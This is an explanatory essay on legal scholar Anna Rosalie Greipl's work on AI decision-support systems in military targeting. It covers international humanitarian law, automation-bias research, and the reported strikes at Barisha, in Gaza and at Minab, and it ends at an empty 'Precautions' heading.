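# Anna Rosalie Greipl on AI decision-support systems in military targeting

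## Greipl's career and the turn from autonomous weapons to decision support

Anna Rosalie Greipl is a legal scholar in Geneva who works on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. She mainly studies what happens to that law when soldiers and commanders consult artificial intelligence about whom or what to attack. AI decision-support systems (AI DSS) give people analyses, predictions or recommendations for decisions that those people still make. Greipl has written about these systems alone and with a co-author. She also drafted a 2024 expert report on them for both the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and helps victims of war, and the Geneva Academy, which teaches and researches IHL and human rights.

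### Career

Greipl worked at the ICRC as a legal associate in 2018–2019 and as an adviser on urban warfare in 2019–2020, according to her University of Geneva staff page, *Anna Rosalie Greipl*. She then taught at the Geneva Graduate Institute and wrote a doctorate there on the human decision-maker in IHL. In an interview for the institute's *Beyond the Binary* (2025), she said that she had begun with the growing debate about AI and had come to think that the real difficulty lay in the law's own picture of the human being. She defended the thesis on 26 June 2025. It is under embargo until July 2028, so for now its argument is public only in an abstract and in her articles and essays.

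Greipl is very probably now a postdoctoral researcher in the University of Geneva's law faculty. The university's profile lists her in that post and puts her time at the Geneva Academy in the past, but the Academy's profile, *Anna Rosalie Greipl*, still lists her as a researcher there. The university's profile appears more current because its list of her works runs to November 2025, while the Academy's stops at August 2024.

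### One strike, two kinds of system

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three hundred metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and that human observers missed the car. It was detected by software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in images and video. The ground commander called in a helicopter attack, in which the two friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

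In the strike, sensors collected the images, AI software searched them and marked a vehicle, a commander decided to attack it, and aircrews carried out the order. The AI's role ended when it marked the vehicle. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. If one had covered the road that night, someone would have switched it on beforehand with a description of the kind of vehicle to hit, and it would have matched the car to the description and fired without anyone deciding to attack that particular car.

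Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe targeting as a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. They think militaries could use decision support at every step, including the choice of weapon. Armed forces have for decades used programs that give the same answer to the same input every time, such as one that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Software that learns patterns from large amounts of data is newer. Nadibaidze and her co-authors distrust the word "support" because it implies that the tool strengthens the person's part in the decision, and they find many cases in which the tool seems to weaken it.

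Three rules of IHL govern the commander's decision. Their treaty text is mainly in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions.

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 51 protects civilians, and Article 52 extends the protection to objects such as homes and schools.
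- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 51 states the rule, and Article 57 obliges planners to refrain from such an attack, or to cancel or suspend it.
- Precautions: under Article 57, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm.

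Although the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, customary law binds them to the same three rules. At Barisha the commander had to judge who was in the car and what there was time to check, but a detection shows only that a vehicle is there.

### How the debate moved

For more than a decade, governments at the United Nations discussed military AI mostly as a problem of autonomous weapons. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* sums up the broad consensus of those talks that existing IHL applies to weapons that use AI and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use force. Nadibaidze and her colleagues argue that the talks concentrated on the last stage of targeting, the weapon itself, and so overshadowed uses of AI that might matter more.

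A few people had for some time been looking at the earlier stages of targeting. In 2018 the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof was already examining autonomous weapons within the wider targeting process. In November 2022 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy held the expert workshops that led to their joint report. In October 2023, before that report came out, Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, published a post on AI decision support that drew on earlier ICRC conclusions about machine learning. Their main worry was tempo. Analysts who study a neighbourhood's "pattern of life", meaning who moves through it and when, have to observe it as it happens, and no computer can shorten that time. Stewart and Hinds granted that collecting information faster could help commanders spare civilians, but they doubted that time saved early in planning would reliably be used for reflection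 before the attack.

The joint report, which Greipl drafted, followed in March 2024. In August, she and Wen Zhou published the first post in an ICRC series on the subject. The ICRC also published a separate study of military decision-making that year, by Arthur Holland Michel. Nadibaidze and her colleagues cite all three works and thank Greipl and four other readers for comments on their drafts. Greipl was one of several authors who shifted the discussion toward decision support, and the ICRC had started work on the subject before her name appeared on any publication about it.

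The war in Gaza drew more public attention to the matter than any of these texts. Press reports described an Israeli system called the Gospel, which identifies objects to attack, and another called Lavender, which identifies people. Klaudia Klonowska, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, surveyed the experts' reactions in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024). Much of the argument was about how long people spent reviewing each target. An interviewee had told +972 Magazine that early in the war people spent as little as "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bomb. The lawyers Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan replied that the software supplied only the first step and that operational, legal and intelligence staff examined each target separately afterwards. When Klonowska wrote, the Israeli military had not disclosed how long its reviews took, so outsiders could not tell which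 description was more accurate.

Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, two other legal scholars in the survey, argued that an attacker cannot take the required precautions without time to look into a target, whether or not AI is involved. If they are right, a twenty-second review would have the same legal fault if the target list were drawn up by hand. The software matters because it can produce targets fast enough to make such reviews tempting. Klonowska adds that engineers also make legally significant decisions long before any strike, such as choosing whose data to label "Hamas operative" when training a system, or accepting 90 per cent accuracy in a test as good enough.

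### Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought the question to a much larger audience. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Maven Smart System, a software platform that runs on Palantir technology, helped bring the number of targets to more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. On the first day, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Many reports call it a girls' school, though a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council also counted boys among the dead. The mission put the toll at 157, including 123 children, while Iranian state media gave 168.

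Accounts of AI's part have changed over the year. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the Revolutionary Guard compound beside the school had probably been on an American target list for years, and that reviewers missed public information about the school and satellite images showing new walls and a separate entrance. They also said that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and that the compound was neither.

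Later reporting again linked the software to the strike. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, that the targeting platform carried warnings to re-check old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency".

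Both versions begin with an outdated record that people failed to correct. They differ on whether Maven proposed the site. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this point because they took part in the review, though they are anonymous and the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November. In no account did the software order the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person made the final call, but this was his own assessment. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes "from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up the error. That explanation fits what the sources describe at Minab better than the idea that a machine chose the school.

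In September, the UN mission's experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. The US government rejected the report.

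### The 2023 article on criminal responsibility

Greipl's own publications show the same change of subject within a year. In September 2023 she was still writing about weapons. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl 2023) examined the "responsibility gap", the worry that no human meets the conditions for guilt when an AI system causes an unlawful death. Other lawyers had mostly studied accidents, but Greipl asked about people who deliberately use such a system to commit the crime.

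Systems that learn from data make this harder because they can be difficult to predict and explain. Predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate a system's effects precisely and consistently. A reliable system, meaning one that performs a task without failure under stated conditions, may still be somewhat unpredictable. After enough learning, a system's behaviour can become effectively independent of what its designers programmed, and a battlefield presents far more new situations than a chessboard. Explainability is the degree to which a given person can understand why a system does what it does, so it depends on that person's knowledge as well as on the system. A single deep-learning prediction may involve millions of operations, which nobody can trace by hand.

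Operators can use a system without knowing how it works, as people do with a kettle, by watching it and learning what to expect. What they learn is reliable only while conditions resemble those of training. Greipl thinks a soldier could dependably judge whether they do only for very narrow tasks, such as firing at tanks for a strictly limited time in a place with no civilians.

She contrasts this with Article 30 of the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which requires "intent" and "knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the Lubanga case in 2007, the ICC counted the acceptance of a risk as enough. The judges in the Bemba case rejected that view in 2009 and required virtual certainty, which is now the Court's leading position.

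In Greipl's opening scenario, a soldier, A, wants to kill B, a wounded enemy, and activates a learning weapon that does so. Killing a person who is out of the fight is a war crime, and most scholars would have no difficulty holding A responsible, because A wanted the death and someone who wants a result need not be sure of achieving it. A minority of scholars reads "intent and knowledge" cumulatively, so that A must also have known that the death would follow in the ordinary course of events. There is a responsibility gap only on that reading, and even then A may have understood the weapon well enough to have the required knowledge. The minority reading also has a problem unrelated to AI. A soldier who fires a rifle at a wounded man from the limit of its range, hoping to hit, would lack the required knowledge too. That seems a better reason to doubt the reading than to fear a special gap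 for learning machines.

For this case, Greipl proposes that Article 30 cover *dolus eventualis*, the state of mind of someone who foresees a risk and accepts it. This would make it harder for perpetrators to avoid responsibility by blaming an opaque machine, and would give users and developers a reason to establish standards of care. She recognises that the lower threshold would have to apply to everyone accused before the ICC, whether or not their case involved AI.

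In her other scenario, A aims the system at B, but it kills C, another wounded soldier. On the majority reading, a court could convict A of attempting to kill B. But A neither wanted C to die nor was aware that C would, and the Statute does not punish negligence. National laws differ on such cases. English and Italian law transfer the intent to the actual victim because the killer meant to kill a human being and did. The prevailing German view treats the case as attempted killing of the intended victim and negligent killing of the actual one. Greipl finds the German approach closer to the Statute, whose Article 22 requires strict construction and resolves any ambiguity in favor of the accused. Under the Statute, however, that approach leaves no one guilty of C's death. Greipl calls the choice between the victims' claim and the protection of the accused a hard policy question and leaves it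 open. The argument for this gap is stronger than for the one in the opening scenario because it does not depend on a minority reading of Article 30.

She left out cases in which AI only facilitates a crime, and a system that gives a commander information is closer to those cases than to a weapon that kills by itself. Minab would not fit her scenarios either. If the UN mission is right about the point of impact, the missiles hit where people had aimed them, and the mistake, if it was one, was in what those people believed about the building. A lawyer then has to ask what they did to check that belief before they fired, and how far a recommendation on a screen discouraged them from checking.

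## The 2024 expert report by the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy

A main concern of the joint report of March 2024 is how far a recommendation from an AI system discourages people from checking it. The report is based on two online workshops held in November 2022. According to the ICRC's *Expert Consultation report*, the organisers wanted to better understand how AI decision support affects decisions on the use of force, including the choice of targets. An annex lists 36 invited experts from armed forces, ministries, companies and universities. Greipl drafted the report with contributions from Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC, according to the Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024). Its positions are those of the two institutions, not Greipl's alone.

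According to the report, they are not necessarily the experts' positions either. Readers cannot tell how many participants held a given opinion, or whether the officers among them objected to it. A consultation like this is good for finding ways a system could fail, because people who build, buy and use such software have seen different failures, but it cannot measure how often those failures happen. The experts met around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost a year before the war in Gaza, so they had little chance to discuss chatbots that help plan attacks, or the Gospel and Lavender.

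### Decisions, tasks and the wish for speed

The report places decisions on the use of force at four levels. Political leaders decide whether to fight. Strategic decisions set what the armed forces should achieve, operational ones turn those aims into campaigns, and tactical ones concern particular engagements. The harm from an error could range from a false forecast that helps start a war, at the political level, to a false label that kills the people in one car, at the tactical level. Most use of AI seems to be nearer the tactical end. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), think that AI that meaningfully helps set the overall aims of targeting is still mostly an aspiration. Target lists, tracking and damage assessment are current or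 near-future uses.

At any level, a system may perform descriptive, predictive or prescriptive tasks. Marking a vehicle in a video is descriptive, forecasting where enemy troops will move is predictive, and nominating a target or proposing a weapon is prescriptive. These categories overlap in practice, because a program that sorts intelligence reports by relevance also determines, in effect, which ones a tired analyst won't read.

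Armies want these tools largely for speed. Military planners often describe combat as a loop, devised by the US Air Force officer John Boyd, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished reacting to the previous one. Armies also want to use fewer staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite a case in which twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, working with Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Some authors also hope for fewer civilian deaths. Blanchard and Bruun cite a 2023 article by Greipl on urban warfare for the suggestion that AI could improve estimates of collateral damage, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure.

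The annex to the joint report includes an older study in which a planning tool cut 16 hours of work to 20 minutes. The 16 hours are probably person-hours. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment from the same line of research, in which a program called CADET turned a sketch of a brigade's attack into a detailed plan. Experienced observers estimated that a human staff of four or five officers would need three to four hours for the task, or "about 16 person-hours". If the annex uses the same estimate, the tool reduced labour roughly 48-fold but produced the plan only about ten times faster. Nine serving officers judged the plans without knowing which had come from the software. In *AI on the Battlefield*, Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) concluded from their own trial that such tools were ready for use in the near future and did not harm creativity in planning.

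A recent US Air Force exercise produced similar claims. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that human planners took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable. Software was up to 90 per cent faster, and the best software produced viable courses of action 97 per cent of the time. This compares the strongest machine results with an ordinary human result, and other Air Force tests found subtle errors in machine-made plans. Both experiments also concern plans for fighting an opposing force, and a tactically sound plan can still rest on a wrong belief about who is inside a building.

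### How advice goes wrong

Several of the risks in the report follow from how such software learns. A model trained on images learns which patterns of pixels went with which labels. It lacks the understanding of rifles and weddings that makes a human observer hesitate. Armed men who gather in a yard may be a militia or guests at a celebration where people fire into the air. The label "armed group" fits both, but the rule of distinction requires attackers to tell them apart.

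Training data becomes less reliable in wartime. Armies have plenty of recordings from exercises and earlier wars, but few from the war in which a system will be used. Once fighting starts, civilians flee, sleep in schools and drive at odd hours. Behaviour that was suspicious in peacetime becomes ordinary, but a model trained on peacetime patterns will still flag it. The problem is worse when a system uses other people's behaviour to predict whether a person is a threat.

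Labels in the training data can introduce bias. If analysts in an earlier war recorded most men of fighting age as fighters, a model trained on those records will treat age and sex as signs of hostility, and the analysts' assumption will reappear in its output as though it were a measurement. Greipl holds that technical fixes alone cannot solve this problem. The enemy also has good reason to deceive the system, with decoys and camouflage or by corrupting the data from which it learns. Decoys fool human analysts too, but a trick that fools one copy of a model will usually fool every other copy until engineers change the model.

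Greipl's 2023 article had already explained why nobody can trace the millions of operations behind a single prediction. When a system this opaque marks a house without giving a reason, the staff it advises do not know what to check. They may take a second intelligence report as confirmation even though it relies on the same outdated record as the recommendation.

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even when other information conflicts with it. Checking takes effort, which seems wasted when the tool has been consistently right. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera report that people make more automation bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. So users of a more accurate tool may catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though it makes fewer.

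Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so their behaviour can drift from what engineers tested and what a legal review approved. If staff approve most recommendations and those approvals are used as training examples, they reinforce the patterns that produced the recommendations, including wrong patterns.

### Evidence on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human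 analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent probability of changing their answer after the algorithm's advice. As background increased, the probability rose to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

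This is weaker evidence of automation bias than the title suggests. A changed answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve measures reliance, some of which was sensible. Participants already had their knowledge of AI before the experiment, so it does not show whether a course on AI would move a person along the curve.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These are shares of all the rounds counted, including those with correct advice. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and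 attitudes to AI, their estimates were about twice as high, at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, and conclude that people are more prone to distrust algorithms than to over-trust them. The cadets' figure is hard to accept as it stands. About half the advice was correct, so 44.4 per cent of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the 516 rounds they count are close to the total with AI advice of any kind. That total would be about 524, given 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions. Very probably, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who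 had identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept their own.

The lower rate of misplaced trust among cadets is the more solid result, and it is evidence against the assumption that soldiers are especially prone to defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the lower rate but say they cannot prove this. The cadets had volunteered for a short survey that included a guide to the right answer, and they faced no enemy, fatigue or commander waiting for more targets. The study also did not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an experiment in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is closer to practice because it used a detailed replica of a military targeting system.

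Trusting a system too little can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. The anonymous accounts of Minab describe both too much trust in Maven's recommendations and too little in its warnings, so a general instruction to trust the machine less would have helped with only the first.

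### The proposed measures

The joint report proposes several safeguards but expresses doubts about them. One is testing, but testers cannot reproduce a future battlefield or an enemy who adapts after the test. A good test result can also do harm if people infer too much from it. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and the cadets' response was reasonable given what they knew. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the cadets trusted the adviser more because of a description unrelated to its accuracy.

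Confidence scores have a similar weakness. A score such as 95 per cent expresses how well an image or a record fits what the model has learned, and it can be badly wrong in conditions that the training data did not cover. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for the probability that an attack would be lawful. Model cards, short documents that describe a model's training data, intended use and test performance, are a better basis for judging whether a tool suits the task. They help only if someone reads them before the operation and notices when conditions have changed.

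Training should help people do that. But Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on the algorithm more than people with almost none, so a half-day introduction might make officers more comfortable with a system without teaching them where it fails. It seems more promising to run exercises in which the system gives plausible but wrong advice and officers have to find the error.

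The other measures limit how armed forces use the tools. Commanders could slow the process at certain points, for example before they approve a new target, so that someone has time to look for contrary evidence. The pause gives up some of the speed the army bought the software for, and commanders will be most tempted to skip it when the enemy is moving fast. Armed forces could also bar AI from certain tasks. That is easier to enforce than a general duty to think carefully, but the tools use one another's output. A ban on AI that nominates people for attack achieves little if another program has already ranked the same people by suspicion and an analyst copies the top of the list.

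### The line between decision support and autonomous weapons

All these safeguards depend on a person who can still say no. The joint report maintains that decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems raise different legal concerns, because with decision support a person decides on the attack. It also concedes that when an operator is in a hurry, there may be no real human intervention. This makes the distinction harder to maintain, since autonomous weapons are defined by the absence of human intervention.

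Blanchard and Bruun defend a more qualified version of the distinction. They argue that autonomous weapons execute targeting decisions, while decision-support systems inform them. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The users' legal obligations therefore differ. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon must assess distinction and proportionality beforehand, and this assessment may become outdated while the weapon is running. Someone who consults a decision-support system can assess the particular target at the time, but may rely on the output instead of their own judgment. Safeguards for autonomous weapons include limits on target types, area and duration. For decision-support systems, it matters whether users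 can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

They accept, however, that the difference lies in how people use the machine. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Horowitz and Kahn write that errors in Patriot's automated tracking and identification, and an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings, contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Blanchard and Bruun write that, at worst, people use decision support as a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves whatever it recommends. Whether this happens depends on the setting in which people use the system, whether it connects directly to a weapon, and who must authorise an attack and how.

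The distinction is still useful despite this concession, but one can conclude very little about a given strike from the category of the system. One has to ask whether the person who approved the strike had the time and information to decide differently. If not, the situation may even be worse than with an autonomous weapon. A careful user of an autonomous weapon at least decides in advance what it may hit, where and for how long. When someone approves a recommendation without examining the target, nobody may have set those limits either, because everyone assumed that a person would examine each target.

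In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, an article in *International Law Studies*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the idea that these systems merely assist humans. They argue that because of this reputation, the systems have largely escaped regulators' attention. They conclude from Israel's reported use of the systems since October 2023 that AI now plays a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They also argue that speed, scale, system error and cognitive bias each make the duty to take precautions harder to fulfil, and that the combination deserves more legal attention than any one of them. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly warns that using AI to accelerate targeting encourages reliance on unverified outputs.

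An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, defends the Israeli systems much as Mimran and Dahan did, by pointing to the human checks that follow the software's first step. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, also think the first stories of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Dorsey and Bo's case study depends on the accuracy of the reports it uses.

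Their legal point does not depend on an exact review time. Later reviews protect civilians only if the reviewers have information of their own and enough time to use it. Both become scarce as the number of targets rises. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) cites an American figure of roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. In a twelve-hour shift, a staff of twenty, the size of the 18th Airborne Corps team, could give each target about fourteen minutes of one person's time. That might be enough to confirm a tank in open desert, but it is not much time to find out who now uses a building in a town. Dorsey and Bo are therefore right to reject "human aid" as a reassurance, although the label may still be accurate for a particular system whose users have time to disagree with it.

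For the same reason, Opinio Juris criticises the "red lines" that AI companies draw around fully autonomous weapons. It argues that these promises set a low bar and divert attention from the decision support that the same companies are helping to build. Blanchard and Bruun see three options for governments: adding decision support to the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons, opening a separate process, or dealing with it only within broader discussions of military AI. The existing talks have dealt with human control for a decade, but their mandate covers weapons and they mostly avoid singling out AI. A separate process could cover the whole of targeting, but it would take time and money and might produce contradictory rules. With two sets of rules, a Patriot battery could move from one set to the other whenever its crew changed the firing mode.

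## The ICRC blog post and the three rules on attack

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan and decide on an attack, whichever mode a Patriot crew selects. In the post that opened the ICRC's series on 29 August 2024, Greipl and Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argue that the parties to a conflict, and so ultimately human beings, are responsible for obeying IHL and must answer for violations. People must therefore make the legal determinations, such as whether an attack would be lawful. They may use software to help them identify people and objects, choose a weapon or estimate civilian harm, but its outputs "can inform but must not replace human judgement".

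Zhou and Greipl do not give enough support for the step from responsibility to judgement. A commander who lays a minefield, for example, is responsible for every explosion without judging any of them individually. The rules themselves provide some of the missing support, since Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, add that the IHL standard is that of the reasonable military commander, which makes no sense for a computer.

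It is harder to say when advice replaces judgement. Commanders have always acted on facts that other people established. Zhou and Greipl give the example of a "human rubber stamp", someone who launches an attack because of a system's output without assessing whether the attack is lawful. Relying on an analyst can go wrong in the same way, but the commander can at least ask what the evidence was, and the analyst can admit to guessing.

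Zhou and Greipl also warn that AI cannot fix a targeting policy that breaks the law, and may spread the policy's effects faster and more widely. If an army decided to treat every man of fighting age in a town as a fighter, a program that recognised such men without error would pass every accuracy test and help the army kill more civilians. The fault would be in the definition of a target, which people wrote before using the program.

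### Distinction

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls writing that definition "legal qualification". He finds few signs that states want AI to do it. Once people have decided which class of persons they may attack, staff choose a method and a set of features for recognising members of the class. They then classify individuals, and identify and locate any whose whereabouts they do not know. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, because an error at any of them can kill civilians. A careful legal assessment of a factory protects nobody if the pilots have orders to fly too high to tell it from the factory next door.

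The features matter most for AI. Some are facts that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, while others are proxies that tend to accompany those facts. Wolf uses Lavender as an example, as +972 Magazine described it, though he does not vouch for the account. The reported signs of membership in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. None of these makes anyone a lawful target, and people who flee bombardment also move often.

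A system of this kind learns from people whom analysts have already labelled as fighters, then looks for others who resemble them. Zhou and Greipl urge particular caution when armies use AI to predict the risk certain people pose. They think the training data may even make relying on such predictions unlawful. Under Article 51, a civilian loses protection only while that person takes a direct part in hostilities, and a forecast that someone will probably join the fighting next month concerns conduct that has not happened. Article 50 also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, gives examples of how weak the resemblance might be. A system could link a person to an enemy commander because they went to the same school, or treat all ambulances as targets after fighters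 misused one.

But the objection cannot apply to every inference from other people's behaviour. As Wolf points out, soldiers may attack enemy combatants because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is only a proxy for belonging. It is a reliable proxy when armies make their soldiers wear it and nobody else wears it. Where fighters dress as civilians, a program can combine many weak proxies into a stronger one, but the result is still a probability. It can reasonably prompt an investigation, but the decision to attack has to depend on evidence about what the particular person does or which force he belongs to.

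Zhou and Greipl's principle is hardest to uphold when commanders have declared a whole group open to attack. If every member of the group is a lawful target, the program's factual label of "member" usually also settles the legal question of distinction, unless somebody doubts the label.

### What 95 per cent leaves open

The joint report gives the example of a system that is 95 per cent confident that a person is wearing a uniform. That score concerns only the clothing, so the commander still has to decide whether the uniform is the enemy's and whether the wearer belongs to the enemy's forces. Even a soldier may be protected as a medic, or because they are wounded or surrendering. If the person is a lawful target, the commander must then consider who else is nearby, what the attack would achieve and whether using another weapon or attacking at another time would avoid harming them.

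An army that searches a whole population also faces a statistical problem. The following numbers were invented for this report as an illustration. Of 100,000 people, 1,000 are fighters. A program correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians.

- It flags 950 of the 1,000 fighters (0.95 × 1,000).
- It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 civilians (0.05 × 99,000).
- Of the 5,900 people flagged, 950 are fighters, or about 16 per cent.

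The program is as accurate as its makers promised, yet five out of six people on its list are civilians. Civilians so outnumber fighters that the small share listed by mistake is larger than the number of fighters listed, even though the program lists nearly every fighter. In a barracks, where almost everyone is a soldier, the same program would list few civilians.

Readers therefore need to know what an error rate is a share of. Wolf defines the false-positive rate as the share of non-targets that a system wrongly classifies as targets. In one example, however, he treats a 99 per cent chance that a flagged person is a target as a false-positive rate of one in 100, which is a share of the people flagged. In the invented population, the system wrongly flags 5 per cent of non-targets, but 84 per cent of the people it flags are not targets.

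The press reports on Lavender have the same ambiguity. Mimran and Dahan repeat the claim that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If this meant that it flagged one civilian in ten, a system that rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents would have produced some 200,000 wrong names. But according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the reporting describes tens of thousands of nominations in all. The 10 per cent is therefore very probably the share of listed names that were wrong, which would still mean thousands of people.

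An army can shorten the list by requiring a closer match, but it will then miss more fighters. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows every feature in a set is 99 per cent likely to be a target, but only half of the real targets show them all. If the army accepts people who show nine-tenths of the features, it finds more fighters and flags more civilians. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and that choice affects every name the system later produces.

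### Proportionality

Suppose an enemy mortar stands in a courtyard. Software can compare bombs, fuses and angles of attack and find the combination that would destroy the mortar with the fewest expected civilian deaths. Zhou and Greipl think AI suits this kind of problem because the goal is clear and can be expressed mathematically. If the best option would still probably kill three civilians nearby, the commander must decide whether three deaths are excessive. That depends on whether the mortar is about to fire on a retreating column or has run out of ammunition, and on how much either fact matters.

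No treaty gives a number for "excessive", and there is no agreed unit for comparing the destruction of a mortar with the loss of a civilian life. A programmer could invent one and decide how many lives a mortar is worth, but would then be making a legal judgement about future attacks without knowing the facts of any of them.

For years, US forces used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a higher level. The values were never meant to define what was lawful. Some were as low as zero, while a value of thirty was reportedly used in Iraq. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine. The danger is that people anchor on such a figure. An officer with a cut-off of fifteen may regard a strike with twelve expected deaths as acceptable before asking what it would achieve. A program that used a similar threshold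 to rank targets would be worse in one respect, because the officer might never see the number.

Estimates are still useful. A commander who knows that a strike will probably kill twelve people can apply the rule better than one who has only a vague sense that the area is crowded. But estimates often omit secondary explosions and later effects such as the loss of a water supply, so the true harm may be greater than estimated.

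### Precautions

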